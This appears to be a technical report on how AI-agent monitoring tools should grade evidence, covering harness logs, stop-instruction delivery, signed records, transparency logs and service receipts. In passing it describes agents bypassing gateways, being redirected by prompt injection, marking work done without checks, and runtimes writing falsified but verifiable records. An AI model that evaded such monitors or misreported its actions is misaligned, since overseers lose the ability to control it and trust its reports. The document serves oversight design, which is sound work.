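# How oversight tools should grade and report confidence in claims about AI agent behaviour

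## What a monitoring tool claims, and what it has to go on

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. It can send email, edit files, query databases and run commands, often for long stretches while nobody watches. A monitoring tool is software that gathers traces of what an agent did and reports on them to the people responsible for it, who often check in long after the agent has acted. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examined 45 coding sessions from one developer's workstation and counted 195 returns after more than half an hour of inactivity, with a median gap of 150 minutes. The developer has to rely on the traces to learn what happened during such a gap.

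A monitoring report might state that an agent emailed a contract to an outside lawyer and that it tests its edits. The two claims look alike on a dashboard, but the first may rest on a mail server's delivery log and the second on an automated guess at what a few thousand commands were for. A grade is a label for how well the evidence supports a claim, so whoever assigns one needs to know which traces exist and what produced them.

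### How a run leaves records

A model by itself only produces text. According to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for Claude, the model "never runs anything on its own". Separate software, called the harness, runs the agent, passes on its tool calls and usually writes the log.

The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, a list of tools and the input format for each. To call a tool, the model includes a structured request in its reply. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the parts of this request as an identifier, the tool's name and the input. For an email, the input might be a recipient, a text and an attachment. The harness extracts the input and runs the operation, which changes something in an outside system such as a mail server. It then returns the output to the model under the same identifier, and the loop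 repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

The model's only information about the mail server therefore comes from the tool's description and the result the harness returns. If the harness returns "sent" for a message that never left, the model's later statement that it sent the email will be false, and nothing in the conversation will reveal the error. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and the developer's software only reads which operation ran and what it returned.

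Any of these steps can go unrecorded, because a system logs a step only if someone has set it up to do so. Google's *updates to gmail log events* (2025), for example, announced a new log event for message content that its Gemini model accesses, after customers asked for more detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows an agent querying customer records and then sending an email. The log omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a modified version on the second attempt. Every entry is true, but an auditor could not tell whether the agent had complied with the policy from the start or had tried to get round it.

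A trace of a request also doesn't prove that the requested action happened. Khan and Kumar K S found that 40 (1.1%) of the 3,548 file edits that agents requested in the 45 coding sessions never succeeded. A monitoring tool that logs edits when the agent requests them would show all 40 as done.

### The records of one email

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses records made up for teaching to work through a case in which an agent emails a file to someone outside the firm. At 10:02:11 on 4 March 2026, an authorization server (a component that issues permissions) logs that a named user approved a grant for one recipient and one attachment. The grant identifies the attachment by its hash, a short value computed from the file that changes if the file does. At 10:02:14, the agent's log records the call to the email tool. At 10:02:15, the mail gateway, which every external email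 must pass through, logs the delivery and independently computes the attachment's hash. The recipient and hash match in all three records.

A real email could leave more traces than these. The model provider may hold its own copy of the exchange with the model, as *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed for one provider. *Hearsay* also points out that every harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so a component at those two points can keep a separate account of the run. If the firm uses Gmail, Google keeps a further log. Its fields, listed in *Gmail log events*, include the sender, the recipient, the attachment's name and hash, the application that acted and whether an agent did it. Google does not support the agent details in message-delivery events, however, so a delivery entry does not name the agent. Mail servers also have to add a "Received" line at the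 beginning of each message they receive, under a rule in RFC 5321, the standard for mail transport, quoted in a post in the mailing-list thread *what's not a trace field*.

| Record | Writer | What it can show about the email |
|---|---|---|
| Tool configuration | The operator | Which addresses the agent could write to; no actual sending |
| Copy of the model call | The model provider | The model requested this email with this input |
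| Harness log | The harness | The request, the result it handed back, any click on "confirm" in the chat window |
| Closing message ("I have sent the file") | The model, with the harness filing the text | The agent's own account |
| Process and file log | A component outside the harness, where someone has installed one | Which programs ran, how they exited, which files changed |
| Grant log | The authorization server | Who approved which recipient and which file, and when |
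| Delivery log | The mail gateway | Time, recipient and attachment hash |
| Mail audit log | The mail provider | Sender, recipient, attachment, sending application |
| "Received" lines | Each mail server on the route | The path and the times |
| Delivered message | The recipient's mail system | The text and the file as they arrived |

Few runs will leave all ten. In most deployments only the harness records the run, so its log and the agent's closing message are often all a monitoring tool has.

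A monitoring tool should treat an agent's closing message with particular caution. Khan and Kumar K S examined 322 to-do items that agents had marked complete after editing files, and found no check between the edit and the mark for 186 of them (57.8%). The work may well have been finished in many of those cases, but a tool can't establish that from the mark alone.

### Claims, writers and coverage

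A claim is a statement about what an agent did or tends to do, and evidence must be able to support or contradict it. "Our agent is safe" does not qualify because nobody has specified what would count against it. Zhao asks for four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and the period, the records and their writers, and the rule for deciding. For example, "a person approves every external email" becomes "every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7." That version requires a signed-in person to approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash before the email is sent.

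The new claim is much narrower. It leaves out emails without attachments, allows one approval to cover a batch of documents, and applies to only one version of the policy. A tool that checks only this claim but reports the broader one overstates its result, even if its records are good.

A record is any stored trace of a run, such as a log entry, a receipt, a transcript or a changed file. Its writer is the party or component that produced it and could have written it differently. Someone else may supply the record. In the March case, the authorization server writes the grant log and the firm's identity team exports it. An auditor has to ask about both, because the team could alter or trim the file when exporting it.

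Coverage is the share of relevant actions that a record would have captured if they had happened. Nian and colleagues measure the amount of detail in each entry separately, as record fidelity. A log that registers every database call and omits the queries and the returned data has complete coverage, but an auditor still cannot reconstruct what the agent did.

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, gives a simple ratio for estimating coverage:

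C = M / N

N is the number of events that an independent rule requires, and M is the number of those events that have a validated record. If a policy requires an approval record for each of 40 payments and 38 are found, C = M/N is 0.95. An analyst who takes N from the log itself will leave the missing entries out of both counts and get a perfect score of 38/38. N must therefore come from another source, such as a workflow specification or a gateway's own log. Even then, as Brömme stresses, C = 1 does not prove completeness, because the rule may fail to anticipate some events.

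The strength of an empty log as evidence that an agent did not act depends on whether the log would have captured the action. If every outgoing email must pass through a gateway that was recording all month, an empty gateway log is good evidence that the agent sent no email. The same log is very weak evidence if the agent could have bypassed the gateway.

### Events, tendencies and motives

The claim "The agent sent this email" concerns one event, so one good record can settle it. An email gateway log entry is enough if it has the right recipient and hash and ties the message to the agent. If people share the agent's account, the entry shows that the message came from the account, but not whether the agent or a person sent it.

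The claim "Every external email in March had an approval" concerns a fixed set of events, and it takes more evidence to support than to contradict. One authenticated external email without an approval contradicts it, if the log that should contain the approval is complete. Supporting it requires a matching approval for every recorded email and evidence that no email went unrecorded.

"It tests its edits" concerns a tendency. A few exceptions do not refute it and a few examples do not establish it. What it needs is a rate, and a rate requires a defined set of occasions, a definition of testing and an estimate of how often the counting goes wrong. Khan and Kumar K S supply all of these for their 45 sessions, which contained 893 episodes (stretches of work between one human prompt and the next) in which the agent edited code. A rule-based classifier labelled 224 of them, or 25.1%, as ending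 with no check after the last edit. One of the researchers then audited 30 episodes under each label by hand. The label "unverified" was right in 25 of 30 and the label "verified" in 29 of 30, which gives a corrected share of

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234

or 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%.

The definition of testing affected this figure more than anything else. An earlier version of the classifier put the unverified share at 42.1% because it did not count build commands, quick import checks and improvised test scripts as checks. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the agents' checking actions; far more often, the agent ran the program it had just changed. The claim "it tests its edits" therefore holds for roughly three in four episodes if running the program counts as a test, but looks much weaker if only a test suite counts. The sessions also come from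 one person's use of Copilot's agent mode in the VS Code editor, so the rate may not carry over to other developers or agents.

Claims about motive go further than either kind of claim about action. The records in the table bear directly on the claim "The agent emailed the file to a journalist", but "The agent leaked the file" also implies a purpose. The delivery log would look the same if the agent had misread an instruction, or if text planted in a document in its folder had redirected it (prompt injection). Brömme notes that, to tell these explanations apart, an organisation may need to show which outside content the agent read, what instructions that content held and which actions followed. Such records can eliminate some explanations, but they don't establish the agent's purpose. The agent's own stated reason is also model output and needs supporting evidence.

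Experiments can also help answer questions about cause. *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents* (Gao, 2026) describes a system that reconstructs coding agents' runs from their logs. The system may conclude from a single run that an event occurred or that a check passed, but it needs repeated controlled trials to conclude that one thing caused another. For the journalist's email, this would mean running the agent many times with the planted text and many times without it.

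### A working division of grounds

Four labels describe the basis for most facts in a monitoring report. Conclusions drawn from the records are a fifth case.

A controlled fact is about something the overseer's own component caused, allowed or blocked, and it covers only what that component did. If the overseer's gateway stopped the email to the journalist, the overseer can report that this message did not pass that gateway.

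A signed fact is a statement signed with a cryptographic key. Anyone with the means to check the signature can identify the key and detect later changes to the statement. For example, the grant that the authorization server issued for the March email, which names the recipient and the attachment's hash, is a signed fact if the server signed it.

An observed fact is something that appears in a record, such as a line in the harness log showing that the email tool returned "success". The overseer did not cause it, and it is not backed by a signature.

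A fact is unknown when the available records don't show whether the claim about it is true or false. If a storage failure destroyed the only log of approvals for the hour in question, the report's finding should be that it is unknown whether anyone approved the email.

An inferred claim is a conclusion that a person, rule or model draws from records but that does not appear in any of them. For example, "The agent misread the user's instruction" is normally an inferred claim.

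These labels describe the basis for a claim and are not a ranking. One email can have several of them at once, such as a signed grant, an observed tool call and an unknown reader.

No standard defines the words used to grade claims, and existing systems use them differently. Gao has four grades: "observed", "derived", "inferred" and "experimental". Khan and Kumar K S have five classes, which from lowest to highest are "unknown", "inferred", "observed", "reported" and "verified". A passing result from an independent check counts as "observed" in Gao's scheme, but in the second scheme it can make a claim "verified", two classes above "observed". Someone who switched between the two tools without reading the definitions would misjudge the evidence.

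Standards bodies have concentrated on what to record. OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, publishes a common format for traces of model calls, including calls that request a tool, in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The format still has the status "Development". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends it to agents. The draft ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes capabilities, requirements and an information model for event logs. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao points out that the Act's article on logging does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Neither do the drafts on documentation, evaluation and agent authorization from the US standards institute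 NIST and the Internet Engineering Task Force that were current in September 2026.

Many tools would reduce all this to a single "confidence" value, but Gao makes it a design requirement that sourced facts, mechanical derivations, uncertain analysis and experimental estimates "must not share one undifferentiated confidence field". A value of 0.9 might be a classifier's measured precision, the share of episodes in which an agent ran a check, or a language model's impression of why the agent acted. A reader who doubts the number would need to audit the classifier in the first case, ask how the episodes were chosen in the second, and go back to the transcript in the third. The word "verified" is ambiguous in the same way when used alone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that a report using it also name who or what did the checking, on what evidence, how separate the checker was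 from the agent, and when the checking stopped. Some intelligence services, which faced a version of this problem long before AI agents existed, give two ratings, one for the source and one for the information.

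## Controlled facts: what an overseer knows because its own component acted

For a controlled fact, the overseer can look up what its own component did instead of reconstructing the event from someone else's log. It needs other evidence for whatever happened after the component acted.

| What the component did | Controlled fact | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to forward an email | This message did not pass this gateway | The file stayed inside the firm |
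| Revoked an access key | The key server marked the key as revoked at 14:02 | The agent lost access to the database |
| Ran the test suite on the agent's code | These tests passed on this version of the code | The code works |
| Sent a stop command | The command went out at 14:02 | The agent stopped |

The agent must not be able to alter the component. If the agent can edit the gateway's rules or log, a gateway entry is little more reliable than a line in the harness log. The component also has to work as designed. A program that logs "stop command sent" just before it tries to send the command leaves a false entry whenever the send fails.

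### From the decision to the effect

*Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) distinguishes seven facts about the path from a command to its result. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. The draft covers instructions that restrict a running agent, such as stop, suspend or revoke. An issuer sends the instruction to one or more enforcement points, which are components that can carry it out.

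Suppose a firm wants to stop an agent that is paying the wrong invoices, and one of the enforcement points is a payment gateway. The seven facts are then:

1. A person or a policy engine decided to stop the agent. The software that should act on the decision may crash before it does.
2. The issuer built the instruction and emitted it. It may still get stuck inside the issuer's own systems.
3. The instruction crossed the last boundary that the issuer controls. This doesn't show that the issuer addressed it to the right components.
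4. The payment gateway is on the list of required targets. The message may still get lost on the way there.
5. The gateway received the instruction and matched it to the one the issuer sent. It may still refuse to act on it.
6. The gateway applied or refused the instruction. Even if it applied it, the agent may have another way to pay.
7. Someone observed the intended effect, for example that the agent started no payments in the next ten minutes.

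An overseer that runs only the issuer has controlled facts about what the issuer decided, whether it sent the instruction and which targets it listed. If the overseer also runs the payment gateway, it has a controlled fact about what the gateway did with the instruction. To learn whether the agent stopped paying, the overseer has to look at the agent or the payments.

An overseer can easily overstate the evidence that an instruction was received. A message broker's reply of "accepted" or "queued" shows only that the broker took the message. Abak counts an instruction as received when the enforcement point has read it and matched both its identifier and a hash of its content. Even an acknowledgement from the right component may not show how far the instruction got, because the same "OK" could mean that the component has parsed the message, saved it, queued it or carried it out.

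Abak requires at least four possible outcomes for enforcement: applied, refused, no effect and unknown. "No effect" means the component processed the instruction but nothing changed, as might happen if a stop command arrived after the task had finished. A tool must not fill in "applied" when it has no evidence about enforcement.

"Applied" is still the enforcement point's own report. An observation of the effect needs a defined target, a test and a time window, such as "task X was no longer dispatching tool calls during window W". That observation can corroborate the gateway's report only if the observer is independent of both the issuer and the gateway. A different process name or signing key is not enough to make it independent. Abak's own test software does not meet this requirement because the system under control can write to the enforcement-side record, a limitation that is openly declared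 in the record.

A stop command also has no effect on what has already happened. The draft includes a test case from Iman Schrock of EMILIA Protocol in which one operation enters a payment provider's system just before a freeze and another tries to enter just after it. The enforcement point refuses the later operation. The earlier one stays "consumed or in flight", and its outside effect is unknown until the provider's records show what happened. A report that payments were frozen at 14:02 could therefore be accurate even if money left the account at 14:03.

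### One stop instruction and three targets

Most agents can act in more than one way, so a stop instruction often has several targets. Abak's unit for counting is the pair of one instruction and one target, which the draft calls a delivery obligation. If I is the set of instructions and Tᵢ the set of required targets for instruction i, the set of obligations is

O = {(i, t) : i in I and t in Tᵢ}

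Say the firm sends one stop instruction to an email gateway, a payment gateway and the component that runs the agent's shell commands. There is one instruction and there are three obligations. By the cutoff time, both gateways have confirmed receipt and the command runner has not replied. Every obligation has to fall into exactly one of seven classes:

|O| = confirmed + explicit failure + unconfirmed + substitution + conflict + invalid + indeterminate

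3 = 2 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0

"Substitution" means that a target received different content under the same identifier, and "conflict" means that records contradict each other. "Invalid" means that a record is malformed or can't be verified, and "indeterminate" means that a case is unresolved for a reason other than a missing receipt.

The overall result for the instruction is "inconclusive". Full confirmation would take all three confirmations, and Abak allows an overall "fail" only where there is positive evidence of failure. The command runner's silence is a kind of unknown. If it had returned a rejection, the count would be 2 + 1 + 0 and the result could be "fail". If its receipt arrives after the cutoff, a later report can count three confirmations, but the earlier report should remain available.

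A dashboard might show this result as "67% delivered", which would be a poor guide to the danger because an agent that can still run shell commands may be able to do most of what it could do before. In Abak's draft, "confirmed" means only that the two gateways received the right instruction, not that they stopped anything, and the tool has to report enforcement and effect separately for each of them.

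A tool has to set its list of targets before anyone looks at the replies. If it built the list from the replies, it would find two targets and two confirmations and report complete delivery. The same mistake inflates Brömme's coverage ratio.

An empty list creates a similar problem. If someone has deleted the agent's entry from the firm's register, the rule for finding targets may return none. The instruction then adds nothing to |O|, and the sum balances without it. Abak therefore requires a separate count of instructions:

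|I| = instructions with obligations + instructions with none

The tool must also list each instruction that had no targets and give the reason.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened as it should but failed to close when the pressure fell. The President's Commission on the accident, which reported that October, found that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal to close had been sent. The operators assumed the valve had shut, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes of the accident, some 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of the reactor coolant system's capacity, escaped through the valve and the reactor's let-down system.

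This is a hard case for controlled facts because the light correctly showed that the control system had sent the signal. But the operators needed to know the position of the valve, and the light had no connection to it. The light was there because the same valve had stuck open about a year earlier, so even people who knew about this exact failure chose an indicator that could not detect it.

The light was one of several causes, and the Commission also blamed poor training and mistaken decisions. Still, the operators would have closed a backup valve and stopped the leak if they had realised that the first valve was open. An indicator that read "close signal sent, position unknown" would have given them a reason to close the backup.

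A monitoring tool that changes an agent's status to "stopped" as soon as the stop command is sent has the same flaw. The tool could just as easily display "Stop sent at 14:02, no effect observed yet", which might prompt the person on duty to also revoke the agent's keys.

### Effect states and grades in the Agent Action Capsule

Mih (2026), in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, proposes a record format intended to prevent this kind of misreading. SCITT is an IETF architecture for registering signed statements in an append-only log. A capsule is a record of one agent action, and its effect field takes one of five values. For a payment, they would work as follows:

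| State | What it means for a payment | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The agent intends to pay, but no request has gone out | No hash of a response |
| Dispatched | The request went to the bank, and nobody has observed the result | No hash of a response |
| Confirmed | The party writing the capsule observed the bank's response | A hash of that response |
| Failed | The software running the action reported a failure | A hash of the failure response is optional |
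| Reverted | A later step undid the payment | A link to the original payment |

The main rule is that nobody may write "confirmed" without a hash of the response they observed. If the hash is missing, the capsule fails verification. In these terms, the Three Mile Island light indicated "dispatched", but the operators read it as "confirmed".

The two drafts use "confirmed" differently. In Abak's, it means that a stop instruction has reached its target, while in Mih's it means that someone has observed a response produced by a payment. A tool that imported both kinds of record into a single "confirmed" column would mix up delivery with an observed response.

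Even Mih's "confirmed" does not establish that the money moved. If an attacker forges a success message from the bank, an honest capsule writer will hash the forgery and record a confirmed payment that never took place. A basic verifier checks only that the hash is well formed, so a dishonest writer could fill the field with any 64 hexadecimal characters. Detecting this would require someone to obtain the bank's real response and compute its hash.

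A separate field grades who vouches for the effect. The July 2026 version of Mih's draft has two grades:

- "gate_executed" means that the action went through the gate, a component that decides on actions, and that the gate's software observed the effect boundary directly.
- "runtime_claimed" means that the gate only gave a verdict. The software that ran the action then reported that it was complete, and the capsule records that report.

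If the overseer runs the gate, "gate_executed" corresponds to a controlled fact and "runtime_claimed" to an observed one. The grade is independent of the effect state, so a payment can be "confirmed" even if its grade is only "runtime_claimed". A search for confirmed payments that ignores the grade will return payments with either grade. A planned action has no grade because nothing has happened yet.

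Other developers will invent their own grades, and Mih requires software that reads a capsule to treat any grade it does not recognise as no stronger than "runtime_claimed". The software must not reject the capsule, but it should report the unfamiliar value. A vendor's "hardware_verified" label, for example, gets no extra weight until a public specification defines the term. A method that really is stronger will therefore be undervalued for a while. For a monitoring tool, this seems better than overvaluing a record, because undervaluing one leads to an extra check, while overvaluing it may lead to no check at all.

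The rule already applies to a third grade, "host_served_observed", which the November version of Mih's draft adds for cases where the software hosting a service reports a completion and the capsule writer sees that report. Mih ranks it equal to "runtime_claimed", despite its stronger-sounding name, because the gate did not observe the effect in either case. A verifier built for the July version would not recognise the new grade, so it would correctly rank the grade no higher than "runtime_claimed".

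#### How a verifier catches overclaims

Each capsule also contains a set of assurance values, which the verifier recomputes from the evidence instead of trusting the writer's values. One value describes the effect as confirmed, dispatched but unconfirmed, or not applicable. In the November version, if a capsule is marked "confirmed" but has no response hash, the verifier derives "dispatched_unconfirmed" and fails the capsule.

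Another value describes how the record is stored. A lone capsule is "standalone", a capsule with an intact link to an earlier one is "chained", and a chain whose root is also in an independent public log is "anchored". If the writer put "anchored" but the verifier can't check a proof from a log it trusts, the verifier reports an overclaim and gives the lower value. Writers are allowed to claim less than the evidence supports. The verifier must not use a language model or the network to decide whether a capsule passes, so two verifiers with the same records should reach the same result.

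The verifier does not recompute the grade "gate_executed". The basic checks establish whether a grade is present where the draft requires one and absent where the draft forbids one, but they do not compare "gate_executed" with evidence that a gate handled the action. Software that wrote the grade into its own capsules without using a gate could pass every check. The July version of Mih's draft acknowledges the general problem: a dishonest runtime with no outside witness "can produce an internally valid record of a fiction." A signature would identify the key that signed the record, but would not show that the record is true. An overseer should therefore treat "gate_executed" as a controlled fact only if it runs the gate itself, and otherwise ask for the gate's own log.

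Mih also requires a capsule for every refused or blocked action, since a log of only successful actions cannot show that a gate stopped anything. In the November version, Mih concedes that nobody can tell from the capsules they hold whether this requirement was met, because whoever wrote the capsules may have left some out.

Both drafts are individual submissions that no IETF working group has adopted, so neither is a standard. Abak, an independent researcher, published the current version on 4 September 2026 as an informational document, and it expires on 8 March 2027. Mih's draft has been revised faster. The July version was the third, and the seventh, dated 24 November 2026, expires on 28 May 2027. All the implementations it lists come from Mih's own company, Action State Group, and the ones Abak describes are partial or experimental. The drafts make useful distinctions, but there is little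 evidence yet of how either would work in a large deployment.

### When every action has to pass a gateway

If the agent can send email only through the overseer's gateway, the overseer can block a message there and know that it did not go out. It needs no acknowledgement from the agent, hash of a response or independent observer to confirm this.

The argument is right for that one message, and it is the main reason to build gateways. It is weaker for messages the gateway lets through. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, distinguishes between an action that is eligible to run, one that has run, one whose outcome someone has observed, and one whose outcome is acceptable. A gateway that approves a payment establishes only that the payment was eligible. The payment may fail before it reaches the bank, or the connection may time out and leave the outcome unknown.

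The approval may also be out of date by the time the action runs, for example because someone has changed the file or withdrawn the permission. Koch therefore recommends a second check immediately before the action, covering the item's hash, the policy, the authority and whether anyone has already used the approval. If the gateway makes this check and performs the action in one step, the overseer can report much more about what it let through.

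A harder problem is that the agent may be able to bypass the gateway. An agent that cannot email a file may be able to upload it to a shared drive, paste it into a web form or push it to a public code repository. Security engineers call it "complete mediation" when every relevant action passes through the control. The claim "the agent did not send the file outside the firm" depends on complete mediation, while the claim "the gateway blocked this email" does not.

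Abak treats complete mediation as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. A list of targets can be closed, meaning everyone agrees what to count, and still leave out a path. If the command runner in the earlier example had also confirmed receipt, the firm could have reported delivery to all three named targets, but not that every path was covered. The draft labels a list "verified" if the reader accepts evidence that it covers all the paths that matter, "declared only" if someone has just stated that it does, and "indeterminate" if nobody can tell. Abak also warns that a list can be deceptively small, since a shorter list is easier to confirm in full.

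For some narrow classes of action, a firm can get good evidence of complete mediation. It might run the agent on a machine whose network rules block all traffic except to the gateway, then try to reach the outside from that machine by other routes. The failed attempts are controlled facts, so they cover only the routes the firm tried on the day it tried them. A new tool or a changed network rule can open another route later. A report that relies on the gateway should state which routes the firm tested and when, and Abak requires such a qualification to appear wherever the result does.

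## Signed facts: what a signature proves and what it leaves open

An overseer can rely on its own gateway's log for what the gateway did, but most of its other records come from someone else. Before using one of those records, the overseer needs to know who produced it and whether anyone has changed it since. A digital signature helps with both, but people often take it as evidence of much more.

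### A log with three entries

Software can compute a hash for a log entry just as it did for the attachment in the March email. The hash has the same length however long the entry is, and changing one character of the entry produces a completely different hash. Even an extra space changes the hash, so software has to put a record into a standard format before hashing it. For a sound hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash.

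In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, H is the hash function, and + joins the two pieces of data. Suppose the operator, the firm that runs an agent, keeps a log with three entries. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Original hash | Hash after changing "journalist" to "lawyer" |
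|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 Agent opened customers.csv | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:02 Agent emailed customers.csv to a journalist | b204 | e93d |
| 3 | 10:05 Agent marked the task complete | 51fa | 08c7 |

Entry 3 has the same text in both versions, but its hash changes because it also covers the hash of entry 2. If an intruder edits only the text of entry 2, anyone who recomputes the chain will get e93d where the log has b204. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization gateway for agents that uses this kind of chain to find the first broken link.

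A more careful intruder would also replace the stored hashes with e93d and 08c7 to make the chain consistent again. A digital signature prevents this. The signer has a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. Software computes the signature from the hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. If the operator has signed 51fa, the intruder can compute 08c7 but can't produce the operator's signature on it.

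The operator, however, can. After an incident it could change "journalist" to "lawyer", recompute the chain and sign 08c7, and every check would pass.

### Checkpoints and transparency logs

To rule this out, someone outside the firm has to hold a copy of the latest hash. Suppose the operator sends 51fa to an auditor at 10:10. If the operator rewrites the log that evening, the new chain ends in 08c7 and the auditor can see the mismatch. With this checkpoint, the auditor can also detect that the last entry was deleted. The chain alone wouldn't show the deletion, because the first two entries form a valid chain without the third. The auditor doesn't need to read the log until there is a dispute.

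The copy has to be outside the operator's control. Brömme's earlier paper, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), points out that an append-only log inside the operator's systems still requires people to trust the operator. Even with an outside copy, the operator could have changed entry 2 at 10:08, before the next checkpoint, without anyone noticing. More frequent checkpoints shorten this window, but they cost more and reveal more about when the agent was active.

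A dishonest operator might also give 51fa to one auditor and 08c7 to another. A transparency log, a public log that accepts entries from many parties and only ever adds to them, makes this harder. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value, the root, covers everything. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one. Independent witnesses sign each new root, so the log's operator can't quietly replace an old one. If the agent's operator submitted both 51fa and 08c7, anyone who looked could find the conflict.

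### The claims a signature supports

Brömme's evidence model breaks the vague claim that a record is "verifiable" into narrower claims. Each consists of an event, the property the evidence supports, the mechanism, the assumptions, the limitation and the threat the mechanism is meant to counter.

The worked example is record ae-0042, in which a human analyst approves an agent's action under version 1.3 of a policy. The analyst and two components that classify and release records sign it, and its hash goes into an outside checkpoint. This evidence supports the claim that someone recorded an approval in this form, and it helps if anyone later denies or alters the approval. It depends on the analyst's key being valid and on the role record and policy being available. It does not establish that the analyst was entitled to approve the action or that approving it was wise.

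The same approach gives separate answers for the claims that people tend to read into a valid signature:

| Claim | Does a valid signature support it? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| This key signed these bytes | Yes | To name a person or firm: proof of who holds the key and that nobody else could use it |
| Nobody has changed the bytes since | Yes | None |
| The content is true | No | A record from an independent writer |
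| The signer had authority to act | No | The signer's role, its scope and dates, and the policy version |
| The log is complete | No | A count of expected events from another source |
| The event happened at the stated time | No | Independent timing of the event itself |

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) warn in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, an Internet-Draft for a signed record format, that nobody can detect changes made before signing. If the harness writes "sent" for an email that was never sent, the signed record will contain that mistake. A signer can also omit an entry and sign the rest. Zhao proves that signatures on a party's own entries can't rule out such omissions. Zhao also cites a test in which a harness's hash chain still verified after false information had entered its log.

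Signed records usually contain a timestamp, which can mislead readers about when an event happened. The timestamp in ae-0042 is 15:55 on 6 September 2026, but that is only the time the local system entered. Suppose the agent acted at 15:57 and the analyst approved the action at 15:59, but the system entered 15:55 for the approval. A checkpoint at 16:00 would correctly show that the record existed by then, but an auditor who trusted the timestamp could wrongly conclude that the approval came before the action. A checkpoint at 15:56 that included the record would prove that order, provided the time of the action was also reliable. A firm that requires approval before action could therefore make its gateway hold each action until it receives proof that a checkpoint includes the approval.

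Someone who steals a signing key can forge records that look exactly like real ones, and a signer who regrets a real record can claim that a thief forged it. Birkholz and colleagues therefore treat a signature as enough to stop a signer from disowning a record only when there is also outside evidence of when the signing happened, such as a receipt from a transparency log.

Brömme's model is conceptual, and the paper does not test it on a working system. It is useful for designing a monitoring tool because it requires the designers to write down which claim each check supports.

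### Who holds the key

An operator's signature and a mail provider's signature are very different evidence about an email, even if both use the same mathematics.

| Signer | What the signer can observe | Who could put a false statement under the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's operator | The whole run, including requests that never left the firm | The operator, or anyone who can alter the harness log before signing |
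| Gateway | The actions that pass through it and its decisions on them | Whoever runs the gateway |
| Receiving service | The calls it received and its responses | The service, or someone who has stolen its key |

The operator sees the most of the agent's behaviour, but it has the most to lose from an embarrassing log. Its signature mainly helps detect tampering by outsiders and, when combined with a checkpoint, later changes by the operator itself.

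If the overseer runs the gateway, a blocked email is already a controlled fact, and the gateway's signature helps the overseer convince other people that the email was blocked. If the operator runs the gateway, the signature adds little independent evidence.

How much a signature proves also depends on how it was made. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* issues receipts as QR codes, and in tests 94% of them survived forwarding and other handling across channels. Each receipt contains a tag that the gateway computes with a secret key, using a method called HMAC. The same key is used to make and check the tag, so anyone who can check a receipt could also have forged it. The receipts are good enough for the gateway to recognise its own records, but much less useful for convincing an outside auditor, who would have to trust everyone else who has the key.

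The receiving service is often the best placed of the three, because it took part in the event and usually has less reason than the operator to make the agent look good.

### Receipts from the receiving service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello in which services sign receipts for the calls they receive from agents. The receipts go to the agent's owner, who may be a customer of the firm that operates it. The protocol works as follows:

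1. The owner's agent gets a signed authorization token that contains the owner's public encryption key. Nobody can swap in a different key without breaking the token's signature.
2. The agent calls a service, such as a mail provider, and presents the token. The service checks the token and then performs or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and the result, which is "success", "error" or "denied".
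4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with the service's own key, and submits it to a public transparency log.
5. The owner finds the receipts by the hash of the token, checks the signatures and the proofs from the log, and decrypts the contents.

An attacker who controls both the agent and its operator can rewrite all of the firm's logs but can't forge a receipt from the service, because neither the agent nor the operator has the service's signing key.

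Creating and checking receipts takes little computing time. On a laptop with an Apple M2 chip, Figuera measured a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. A signed receipt is 467 bytes, and the owner could check 100,000 in about 32 seconds. These figures come from a simulated log and leave out network delays. A service could avoid those delays by answering the agent before submitting the receipt, but a crash between the two steps might lose the receipt.

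Persuading services to take part is much harder. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and concedes that services have no reason to issue receipts today. Regulation might change this, and so might payment systems that settle only when there is a receipt.

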